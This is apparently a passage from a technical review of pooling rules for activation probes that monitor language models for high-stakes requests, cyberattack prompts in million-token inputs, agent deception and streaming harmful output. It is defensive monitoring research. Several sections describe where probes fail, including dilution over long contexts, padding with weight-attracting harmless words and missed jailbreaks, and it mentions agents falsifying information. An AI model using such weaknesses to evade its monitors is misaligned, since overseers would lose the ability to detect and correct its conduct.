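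ℓₙ₊₁ = m + log[exp(ℓₙ − m) + exp(e − m)], with m = max(ℓₙ, e), and β = exp(e − ℓₙ₊₁).

The exponents are never positive, so nothing overflows. The method also works with a position term, even one that counts back from the end of an unfinished response. Counting from the end instead of the beginning subtracts the same constant from every attention score, so the weights stay the same. The method does not work for probes with several layers of attention.

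McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B uses 16,384 operations per token, twice as many as a mean probe. The model itself uses about 140 billion operations per token, so the difference between the two probes is negligible.

### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on activations from Llama-3.3-70B: the mean, the maximum, the last token, a soft maximum with a temperature of 5, single-head attention, and the highest average over 40 neighbouring tokens. These probes estimate how much is at stake in a conversation, not whether the model is honest.

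The training data were about 8,000 synthetic messages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then generated messages that someone in each situation might send. The messages varied in tone, style, language and length, from about 20 to 200 words. The researchers discarded ambiguous cases and used a word-count classifier to find and remove messages in which words such as "minor" revealed whether the stakes were high or low.

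The probes were tested on six outside datasets, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. The largest had 2,984 conversations between people and an assistant, and another had 1,513 prompts written to provoke harmful replies. The other four covered tool use, medical records, mental health and doctor-patient dialogues.

Attention, the soft maximum and the mean did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, so the researchers used it in most later experiments, but the soft maximum did slightly better on the test data. The last token did consistently poorly. The maximum and the 40-token window came close to the top three only on the doctor–patient dialogues, a test set of just 86 examples.

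McKenzie and colleagues attribute this ranking to a label that depends on the whole conversation. That fits the mean's good results but explains the last token's failure less convincingly, since the last activation can draw on all the earlier text. The final token may also have played a different role in the test data, because the training examples were single messages while many of the test examples were conversations with several turns.

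The temperature of the soft maximum may help explain why the top pooling methods performed so similarly. At a temperature of 5, a token must score 5 points higher than another to get 2.7 times its weight. If most token scores lay within a few points of each other, the soft maximum was nearly a mean.

With little training data, the mean did best. Attention and the soft maximum overtook it only with more examples. Attention has twice as many weights to learn as the mean, but the soft maximum has no more than the mean, so the number of weights cannot fully explain the difference. Uneven weighting also makes training updates noisier, because each response's update depends mainly on a few tokens.

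The attention probe's average AUROC on the test data was 0.916. Attention probes on two smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor that used a separate language model caught 55%.

Two examples show how the query and the value direction interact. In a message about laundering money, "launder" and "money" had both high token scores and high attention scores, and the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In another message, "jammer" had a high token score, but "research" and "purposes" had the largest attention weights, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. Attention can therefore use context to discount an alarming word. This may also make the probe easy to evade by adding words that attract weight and have low token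 scores.

The probe made related mistakes on prompts that the researchers wrote to challenge it. It classified a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". It also scored a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, followed by a request for instructions on harassing people, lower than it would have scored the harmful request alone. Separate weights therefore do not eliminate the sensitivity to conspicuous words that affects maximum-based rules, and harmless text can still dilute the score.

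### Where learned weights help

EleutherAI tested attention probes on a wider range of properties, using two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, and two collections of datasets. The first, MOSAIC, includes jailbreak attempts, banking queries, product reviews, news and code. The second, Neurons in a Haystack, comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on MOSAIC, while last-token probes generally did better on Neurons in a Haystack.

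On MOSAIC, attention with eight heads was more accurate than the mean on most datasets, but a single head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Neurons in a Haystack, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to the mean or the last token, whichever suits the dataset better. This makes attention useful when nobody knows in advance where the evidence lies, as with most kinds of misconduct.

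An attention probe can perform worse than a pooling rule it is able to imitate. On some datasets in Neurons in a Haystack, it did worse than last-token readout, which it could have matched exactly with a large enough position term. A comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of attention if it trains every probe with the same optimiser. EleutherAI trained its attention probes with AdamW, which takes many small steps, and its main mean probes with LBFGS, which suits small smooth problems. Eight-head attention always beat mean probes trained with AdamW, but only usually beat those trained with LBFGS.

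In their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. In an additional experiment, they trained each type of probe on Gemma-2 9B from 100 random starting points, using 12 public datasets with training and test data from the same source. The median AUROC was 0.975 for attention, equal to the best design that an automated search had found, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in an earlier study and 0.814 for their own linear probe. They attribute the linear probe's low score to training settings chosen for much larger probes, so 0.944 is the fairer comparison.

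Kramár and colleagues conclude that attention may be the best choice when a probe is used on data that resemble its training data. Their attention probes also contained the small neural network, so the advantage of 0.031 over logistic regression does not measure the effect of pooling alone. They suggest that the network may explain the largest improvement over published scores, from 0.86 to 0.94 on a dataset of everyday moral judgments.

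In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, some changes in the data had little effect on attention probes. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70%. The attention probe failed on very long prompts, as a later section describes.

Two other studies of harmful content also found that learned weights worked better. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) compared four designs on Llama-3.2-1B and found that attention gave a stronger safety probe than the mean, a soft maximum or a small neural network on the averaged activations. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports an F1 of 86.0% for learned token weights on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 82.8% for direct pooling. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, probes trained on other data scored 64.8% with learned weights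 and 53.3% with direct pooling. The version with learned weights had about 30 times as many parameters, which may account for part of the difference.

Attention pooling can also do worse than mean pooling. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to recognise a model's own unsafe replies. To make a probe usable on several models, they described each token by its angles to 600 reference examples instead of by its activation. Attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling on both datasets with these features, but the two performed about equally with ordinary activations.

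Unsafe replies were rare in the training data, and Bakker and Louizos suspected that the query had too few examples to learn which tokens mattered. Weighting the rare class more heavily improved attention pooling considerably but did not close the gap. On one dataset, attention pooling performed close to mean pooling on short replies but worse on long ones, which contain more tokens to select from. Labelled examples of deception or sandbagging are usually scarce too, so attention probes for misconduct could have the same problem.

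### What the weights select in audio

Speech research has examined attention weights more directly. In *Attention Mechanism in Speaker Recognition*, Wang, Okabe and colleagues (2018) asked whether the weights reflect how useful a frame is in general or only suit the network that learned them. In one recording, the correlation between the weights and a speech detector's output was only 0.37, which suggests that attention does more than separate speech from silence and noise.

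They then swapped parts between a network trained with attention and one trained without it. Both networks pooled the mean and standard deviation of the frame features. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) on Cantonese and Tagalog telephone speech after training on English.

| Frame features from | Weights | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention | Equal | 11.47% |
| Network with attention | Learned | 11.10% |
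| Network without attention | Learned by the other network | 11.06% |
| Network with attention | Equal | 18.06% |

The learned weights worked just as well on features from a network that had never used them. They also improved the older i-vector method, from 13.04% to 12.18%. So the weights must capture something about the frames themselves. But the attention network's features performed much worse when all frames were weighted equally. Because that network had learned to give some frames little weight, training did little to improve those frames' features.

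A probe's value direction adapts to the attention weights in the same way, although the probe cannot change the activations it reads. Tokens with tiny weights barely affect the loss, so their token scores can be far too high or too low. Averaging an attention probe's token scores, or raising an alarm on the highest one, may therefore work badly even if the probe is accurate. The previous section described the same problem in sound detectors, where attention hid false detections in recordings without the event.

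The gain from attention in the speaker test was small, and a simpler rule matched it. Wang and colleagues got an error rate of 11.02% without attention when they weighted each frame by the probability that it contained speech. Multiplying these weights by the attention weights reduced the error rate to 10.60%. A comparable step for language models is to remove formatting markers and other uninformative tokens from the scored span, as Bajwa and Poesio do. Doing this by hand may remove some of attention's advantage over a plain mean.

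Attention might also adapt to evidence of different lengths. *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly Labeled Data* (Tsubaki, Imoto and Ono, 2022) compared pooling rules for detecting 25 kinds of sound, from brief ones such as typing to long ones such as a passing lorry. The table gives the F1 for three sounds and the average over all 25.

| Pooling | Keyboard typing | Bird singing | Large vehicle | All sounds |
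|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 12.13% | 52.57% | 14.59% | 15.04% |
| Average | 10.66% | 49.22% | 14.79% | 14.67% |
| Exponential softmax | 11.36% | 51.48% | 15.05% | 15.04% |
| Attention | 11.50% | 52.53% | 14.61% | 15.19% |

Tsubaki and colleagues conclude that the maximum suits brief sounds, the average suits long ones, and attention balances the two. The figures support the first claim better than the others. The maximum beat the average by 1.5 points on typing, but the average's lead on large vehicles was only 0.2 points. Attention was not meaningfully better than the maximum on large vehicles. Attention had the highest score averaged over all sounds, by 0.15 points, but exponential softmax was slightly ahead when every frame counted equally (33.34% against 33.09%).

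### Reading the weights as an explanation

An attention probe assigns a weight to every token, so a monitor could highlight the words with the largest weights as the reason for an alarm. These words sometimes look sensible, as when EleutherAI found that a probe on short biographies gave large weights to words related to gender. However, research on text classifiers gives reasons for caution. Much of this research used small networks that pool their internal states with a trained query, which closely resembles an attention probe. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes this design.

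Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with measures of how much each word influenced the prediction. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get an equivalent prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights of trained classifiers and observed how the output changed. Larger weights tended to influence the output more, but the relationship was too noisy to rely on.

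In the four-token example, different weights can produce the same score. The probe put 81% of the weight on the third token and scored 1.85. Putting 57% on the first token, 43% on the fourth and none on the others also gives 0.57 × 4 − 0.43 × 1 = 1.85. If all the token scores were equal, every set of weights would give the same result. This is a practical concern for language models because context spreads information across many activations, and their token scores may be similar.

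A better measure for an attention probe is the weight multiplied by the token score, since these products add up exactly to the pooled score (apart from b). Even so, a product does not show what would happen without the token. Removing token i and rescaling the other weights lowers the score by

aᵢ(v·xᵢ − s)/(1 − aᵢ),

with b = 0. The third token supplies 1.62 of the 1.85, or 88%, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.64, because the first token's high score then counts for more.

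Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in 2019 that the earlier results do not rule out attention weights as an explanation, and they proposed tests for when the weights can serve as one. In one test, they set all the weights equal. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) notes that classifiers with equal weights performed comparably on some datasets, which suggests that attention was not essential there. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) likewise found that weights agree with other measures of importance only when the prediction depends on attention. According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), this was true for tasks that compare two texts but not for tasks that classify a single text, as a response-level probe does.

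Testing a probe with equal weights means comparing it with mean pooling. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, mean pooling did almost as well as attention pooling, so there is little reason to think that the probe's outputs depended on its particular weights. There is more reason to think so for Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probe, which concentrated its weight on the word that echoed the user's claim and outperformed mean pooling on new data.

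Even an exact account of the pooling step describes only how activations affect the score. The activation at a full stop may carry the meaning of the whole sentence, so a large weight there is little evidence that the punctuation itself matters. Researchers can test a word's influence directly by deleting or replacing it and running the language model again, as McKenzie and colleagues did with "emergency". For a suspected lie, a researcher could replace the false statement with a true one and leave the rest of the response unchanged. If the score barely changes, the false statement did not cause the high score, however much weight its tokens had.

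## Pooling over very long inputs

Attention weights add up to 1, so each token added to a text takes some weight from the others. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much this matters when a text grows to about a million tokens, and compared attention with other pooling rules. Their probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and do not monitor the model's own conduct.

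### One request in a million tokens of code

The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Except in one comparison, the training data included no long prompts, and the researchers also set each probe's threshold on short prompts. The long prompts therefore test whether probes fitted to short text still work on much longer text.

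To build a long harmless prompt, the researchers took a coding request from real traffic and asked Gemini to recall GitHub repositories with related content. They then added code from those repositories until the prompt was close to the model's limit of 1,040,000 tokens. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt.

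The test included 812 long harmless prompts, but the number of long attacks is less clear. Kramár and colleagues had 436 left after removing attacks whose request also appeared in the training data, but nearly all their published miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that they tested on 231 attacks. A miss rate of 0.4% would then mean one missed attack.

### Five rules and their errors

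The simplest probe is linear and uses mean pooling. The second rule keeps that probe's trained weights w but replaces the mean with an exponential moving average, which researchers at Anthropic had proposed in 2025 for long inputs. Starting from E₀ = 0, each token updates the average, and the final score is the highest value that the average reaches:

Eᵢ = ½ w·xᵢ + ½ Eᵢ₋₁ and s = maxᵢ Eᵢ.

The newest token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8, so the last four tokens hold about 94% of the weight.

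The other three probes score vectors yᵢ that a small neural network computes from the activations. One is the ten-head attention probe from the previous section. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the query and keeps the highest token score for each head h:

s = Σₕ maxᵢ (vₕ·yᵢ).

The last rule applies attention only within windows of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest window score. For one head, with aᵢ = exp(q·yᵢ), the score of the window ending at token t is

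(Σ aᵢ v·yᵢ) / (Σ aᵢ), where both sums run from i = t − 9 to t.

The next table gives the errors on long prompts. The probes were trained only on short prompts, except for the attention probe in the last row, which was also trained on long ones.

| Rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
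| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Mean pooling almost never flags a long prompt, whether or not the prompt contains an attack. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 4 per token and the ordinary code around it scores −2. The mean is −1.4 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, clearly above the score for code alone, but −1.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. A mean over so much code hardly varies, which explains both the missed attacks and the low false-alarm rate.

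Attention pooling fails in nearly the same way. Suppose the request's tokens have attention scores 5 points higher than those of the code's tokens, so each gets about 148 times the weight. In the 1,000-token prompt, the request holds 94% of the weight and the pooled score is 3.7. In the 900,000-token prompt, it holds only 1.6% and the score falls to −1.9. For the request to hold half the weight, the gap would have to be about 9.1 points, compared with 2.2 in the short prompt. Training on short prompts does not push the query to produce such a large gap.

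A window avoids this because its formula leaves out the weights of tokens outside it. A window that falls inside the request scores 4 in either prompt. The moving average gets within 0.01 of 4 after ten tokens of the request, and the maximum for a single head reaches 4 immediately. All three rules therefore find most of the long attacks.

These pooling methods differ in how often harmless text produces a high peak. In the first section's worked example, token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a ten-token lie raises them by 3. Among a million harmless tokens, the highest single score would be about 4.9 on average, more than the lie's own peak of 4.5. The moving average has as much noise as an average of three tokens, so its highest harmless value would be about 2.8. For a plain average over ten-token windows, the highest harmless value would be about 1.5, well below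 the 3 that the lie reaches. This fits the low false-alarm rate of attention windows, although attention weights the ten tokens unequally and so cancels less noise than a plain average.

The moving average has nearly twice as many false alarms as MultiMax, although by this reasoning it should have fewer. This is probably because the moving average uses a linear probe trained with the mean, which can leave individual harmless tokens with high scores, whereas MultiMax was trained with the maximum.

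Kramár and colleagues describe the weakness of attention differently, writing that its weighting ["suffers from overtriggering on long contexts"](S6), which would mean too many false alarms.

Their results show the opposite, with no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts and misses on most of the attacks. In the same passage, they say that MultiMax prevents "dilution of the signal", and the figures do show dilution.

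### How far the long-prompt results can be trusted

Changing the threshold trades misses for false alarms, so each pair of figures is one point on a curve. A second set of results, which gives misses a fifth of the original weight, adds another point for each rule. In that set, the moving average missed 4.76% of long attacks with 4.19% false alarms, and MultiMax missed 3.90% with 3.33%. Attention windows at their original threshold missed fewer attacks (3.03%) and had fewer false alarms (1.23%) than either, so their advantage does not come from the threshold alone.

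The second set also shows that a single summary figure can hide a failure. Kramár and colleagues combine all error rates into one weighted error, in which misses count for less. Plain attention missed 92% of the long attacks, yet its weighted error was 0.94%, close to the best probe's 0.87%.

False alarms grew surprisingly little with length. Attention windows flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts and 1.23% of long ones. If false alarms arose independently along the text, a hundredfold increase in length would have raised 0.7% to about 50%. Ordinary code seems to be an easy case because few passages resemble a request for an attack. A long prompt full of security research might produce many more false alarms.

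Every rule that worked on long inputs also detected long attacks more reliably than short ones. Attention windows missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, while MultiMax missed 15.31% and 0.4%. This may be partly because the long attacks used different requests. The surrounding code may also have contributed. If Gemini chose repositories related to the harmful request, some may have contained hacking tools, and a rule based on peaks could respond to those instead of the request. Placing the harmful and harmless requests in the same code would rule this out.

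### Using one rule in training and another in use

A probe can be trained with one pooling rule and used with another, as with the moving average. Kramár and colleagues tested several such combinations, using short prompts to reset the threshold for each one.

| Trained with | Used with | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
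| Mean | Moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum per head | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention windows | Attention windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention windows | Maximum per head | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention windows, 20 heads | Attention windows | 5.19% | 1.0% |
| Attention windows, 20 heads | Maximum per head | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| Maximum per head | Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
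| Maximum per head, 20 heads | Maximum per head | 0.0% | 82.14% |

Using a different pooling rule for monitoring than for training can help. Mean and attention pooling give many tokens a training signal, while max pooling is much less sensitive to how much harmless text surrounds an attack. Training with mean or attention pooling and monitoring with max pooling could combine these advantages.

The combination fails when the new rule depends on scores that training did not control. In an attention probe, these are the scores of tokens with tiny weights. The maximum does not use the weights, and a million tokens of code are likely to include some harmless tokens with very high scores. With a maximum, the attention probe flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security, so length was not the only problem.

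Training with windows controls these scores better. Only ten tokens share the attention weight at a time, and the loss depends on the highest window, so training is more likely to penalise a high score on a harmless token. Switching this probe to a maximum per head barely changed its results on long prompts. The switched version had the lowest weighted error of all the probes trained only on short prompts (2.50%, compared with 2.64% for using windows throughout). Kramár and colleagues still preferred windows throughout, because the switched version's results were much less certain.

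A probe can also fail on long inputs when it uses the same pooling rule in training and in use. MultiMax with 20 heads did this and flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. One likely cause is that its score is a sum of maxima, and each maximum tends to rise with length. If a longer harmless text raises every head's maximum by 1 point, the total rises by 10 points with ten heads and by 20 points with twenty. If the heads' noise is independent, the noise in the total grows only with the square root of the number of heads, so the shift does more damage as heads are added. Chance may also have contributed to the high false-positive rate, since probes that use a maximum per head varied widely between training runs.

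### Training on long prompts and searching for new rules

Attention can handle a million tokens if it learns from examples of that length. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17% of harmless prompts. The probe that missed 88% used the same formula, so its failure came from what its query had learned.

This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The main obstacle is the size of the activations. If each activation had 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, a single prompt of a million tokens would take up 10 gigabytes, and a thousand such prompts would take up 10 terabytes. The full set did not fit in accelerator memory, even across a large cluster, so Kramár and colleagues had to build a system that moved data in and out during training. They also rotated between short and long prompts to keep the mix of data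 consistent throughout each pass through the training set.

Attention windows achieved almost the same result without the extra resources needed to train on long prompts. They missed 3.03% of long attacks, about seven out of 231, compared with about three for the probe trained on long prompts. With so few misses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for a better rule automatically, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score well. The search started from an attention probe and produced about 2,500 designs. An early one was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design computes features from each token, multiplies each feature by a learned gate, and pools with

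[maxᵢ gᵢ, −minᵢ gᵢ],

where gᵢ is the vector of gated features for token i. A linear classifier then scores the result. Keeping the lowest value of each feature as well as the highest lets the classifier use strong evidence in either direction.

The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. Encouragingly, the search moved from attention to a maximum without a hint. But it scored its designs partly on long prompts, though it didn't train them on any, so this result is a weaker test of generalisation than the results for attention windows.

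### No rule won on every kind of change

The test data changed in several ways, including length. "Hard negatives" are harmless prompts or conversations about security that resemble attacks. In the multi-turn attacks, the harmful aim emerges gradually. The jailbreaks apply known tricks to harmful requests, and in the rewritten attacks Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the request in a story. The first two columns of the table show false alarms, and the rest show missed attacks.

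| Rule | Hard negatives, short | Hard negatives, multi-turn | Multi-turn attacks | Jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.41% | 8.20% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 16.78% | 75.41% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 10.07% | 3.28% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| MultiMax | 4.70% | 3.28% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% |
| Attention windows | 6.71% | 11.48% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
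| Windows, used with maximum per head | 12.75% | 11.48% | 22.01% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 5.37% | 6.56% | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 7.04% | 4.92% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |

The moving average missed the fewest multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, so it mostly detected talk about security. MultiMax did well on hard negatives but poorly on rewritten attacks. Attention windows did well on jailbreaks but missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps because an aim that builds up over a conversation doesn't show in any ten neighbouring tokens. The multi-turn false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so 3.28% is probably two flagged conversations out of 61, and small differences in that column mean little.

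The probe trained on long prompts still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of rewritten ones.

### A brief lapse in a long agent transcript

AI developers also want to know whether an agent misbehaved at some point during hours of work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before reviews by other models and people. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. No published study seems to have repeated Kramár and colleagues' comparison on long transcripts in which the model itself briefly misbehaves.

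The same dilution arithmetic would apply. If 50 tokens of a 100,000-token transcript reveal a lie, they make up 0.05% of a plain mean, and an attention probe must score them about 7.6 points above the rest to give them half the weight. But an agent that has falsified a result may have to keep its later reports consistent with it, and later activations could reflect this. The mean would then do better than it did on the Gemini prompts. Sabotage could also consist of several steps that each look harmless, and a ten-token window cannot span them.

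The background would also be harder to distinguish from misconduct, because agents read error logs and security warnings and honestly report their own mistakes, all of which may resemble it. Results from Alfano and colleagues show how much the background matters. They tested monitors for cyber misuse on 6,282 agent transcripts of up to 221,000 tokens, many of them about security. At one setting, their main probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless transcripts in that set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some longer than a million tokens.

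Their tests also score the model's assistance separately from the user's requests, although the misuse still begins with the user. The next table compares three probes trained on long transcripts with labels for chunks of text. It reports AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives false alarms on the ordinary coding sessions.

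| Probe | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful transcripts | Coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.56% |
| Separate score for each token | 0.823 | 0.939 | 0.65% |
| Attention over all text so far | 0.782 | 0.930 | 1.62% |

The recurrent network updates a small memory at each token. Attention was the weakest of the three on every task, despite being trained on long transcripts. It did worse than even a probe that scores each token with no memory. The gap was largest for finding the harmful part of a transcript. One explanation is that an attention score covers everything up to the current token, so a harmful request with a large weight keeps the score high during the harmless text that follows.

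All methods detected harmful chunks less accurately as more text preceded the chunk. Alfano and colleagues caution that the content changed along with the length, and only 29 transcripts had chunks after more than 128,000 tokens.

They also trained the recurrent probe on the same data with either one label per transcript or chunk labels. Transcript labels gave slightly better detection of harmful transcripts, by 0.011 to 0.017, but were far worse for finding the harmful chunks, by 0.22 to 0.29. Transcript labels may therefore be enough to decide which transcripts need review, but a monitor that has to stop an agent at the right step needs finer labels.

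*AgentDecept* (2026) measures detection of a model's own misconduct more directly, though with only one kind of probe. It tested linear probes on tool-using agents that falsified information, concealed it or gave evasive answers. The agents ran on Gemini, and the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. For falsification, the AUROC was 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

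These false-positive rates are per turn, but the detection rates are per transcript. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a transcript and errors are independent, a 2% false-positive rate per turn produces false alarms on 33% of harmless 20-turn transcripts. Lowering that 33% to 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn. Halving the per-turn rate from 2% to 1% cut detection by two thirds, so the probe would probably catch very little at 0.05%.

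Scoring each step separately keeps the scored span short. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that may leak a secret, and its main probe reads one activation just before the model starts each reply or tool call. For a model that reasons privately first, a second probe takes the maximum over the reasoning tokens of that call alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also score each step separately, adding the same short question after each one. The score for a step covers the same amount of text early and late in a transcript, but a longer transcript still produces more scores and so more chances of a false alarm.

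## Pooling while a response is still being written

A monitor can pool over all the tokens of a finished response, but if it has to stop a harmful answer midway, it has only the tokens written so far and must decide again after each new one. The published work on this problem concerns users seeking dangerous help, mostly with biological or chemical weapons, not deception by the model.

### One label, many decisions

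The usual rule is to raise an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) states it formally. If s_t is the score after t tokens and higher scores mean more harm, a response triggers an alarm when

maxₜ s_t > threshold.

A streaming monitor therefore takes the maximum of s_t over time, whatever pooling rule produces s_t. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a response after every sentence and counts a false positive if the guard flags any prefix of a harmless response, even if the guard would have passed the complete text.

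This extra maximum makes mean pooling flag more harmless responses. In the first section's worked example, harmless token scores have a standard deviation of 1, so their average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would almost never flag a finished harmless response of that length. If the monitor applies the same threshold to the average after every token, 31% of harmless responses trigger an alarm on the first token alone.

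Max pooling avoids this because the highest score so far never falls as the text grows, so checking every prefix gives the same verdict as checking the finished text once. The same is true of the score of the highest-scoring window, and of the average score of the k highest-scoring windows once there are k of them. Scores from the mean, the soft maximum and attention pooling can rise above the threshold and then fall back below it.

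Training has a separate difficulty, which Cunningham and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, and only one of them goes on to harmful content. If the loss applies each exchange's label at every position, a score z in the shared opening contributes

−log σ(z) − log(1 − σ(z)),

which is smallest at z = 0. The probe learns to give the opening a 50% probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

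### Averaging in training, a moving average in use

An earlier Anthropic study avoided per-token labels by training on one averaged activation vector per text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The probes read only prompts, but one version scored every token, as a streaming monitor would. It kept the highest value of the moving average described in the previous section, but computed it from probabilities instead of raw scores:

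E_t = ½ σ(w·x_t + b) + ½ E_{t−1}, with E₀ = 0.

Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores limits the effect of a single token. If the average starts at zero, one token can raise it to at most 0.5, and passing 0.9 takes at least four tokens. With raw scores, a single token that scores 20 raises the average from zero to 10.

The study compared the moving-average probe with one that used the mean throughout, and with one that appended a question about biological harm and read a single token after it. It scored them by log-space AUROC, which averages the true-positive rate over logarithmically spaced false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Chance is about 2%. The moving-average and appended-question probes did about equally well, and both scored between two separate classifiers that used roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The mean probe was trained by the same procedure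 as the moving-average probe, but it did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness of mean pooling to dilution in long inputs. They tested the probes on a fixed set of attacks. The human-written attacks targeted other Claude models, and their writers knew nothing about the probes, so the study does not show how well the probes would resist someone trying to evade them.

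### Weighting the loss towards suspicious windows

*Constitutional Classifiers++* builds the streaming problem into training. Its linear probe reads the activations of all layers joined together, and the first step is to average the token scores over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ (w·x_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to M − 1.

One extreme token now counts for only a sixteenth of a window's score. The second step computes the logistic loss ℓ_t at each window and weights it by how harmful the window looks to the probe:

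L = Σₜ αₜ ℓ_t, with αₜ = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄_u/τ).

The soft maximum of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights to combine scores into one prediction. Here the weights combine losses, so the probe still makes a separate prediction at every position.

Suppose an exchange has four windows that score −4, −4, −4 and 2, and τ = 1. The last window gets 99.3% of the weight. The table shows the loss under each label.

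| | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange labelled harmful | 3.05 | 0.16 |
| Exchange labelled harmless | 0.55 | 2.11 |

With equal weights, the harmful exchange has a large loss because three of its windows look harmless, even if those windows really are harmless. Softmax weighting almost removes this penalty. It also roughly quadruples the loss when the same high score occurs in a harmless exchange, where it would cause a false alarm.

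The weights depend on the scores, so training can lower the loss by shifting weight between windows. The full gradient for one window is

∂L/∂z̄_t = αₜ [σ(z̄_t) − y + (ℓ_t − L)/τ].

For a window that scores −4 in the harmful exchange, the bracket is −0.98 + 3.86 = 2.88. Because this is positive, training lowers the score of the harmless-looking window further. Alfano and colleagues use a variant that treats the weights as constants, which removes the last term. Training then raises the window's score, but only slightly, because its weight is 0.2%.

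As in soft-maximum pooling, a lower temperature τ puts more of the weight on the highest scores. The effect of a temperature also depends on the number of windows. Suppose sixteen windows score 2 and the others score −4. At τ = 1, the sixteen get 68% of the weight if there are 3,000 others, but only 24% if there are 20,000. At τ = 0.1, they get practically all of it in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1. Alfano and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and chose 0.1 for their main probe, though they compute the weights within labelled chunks instead of whole conversations.

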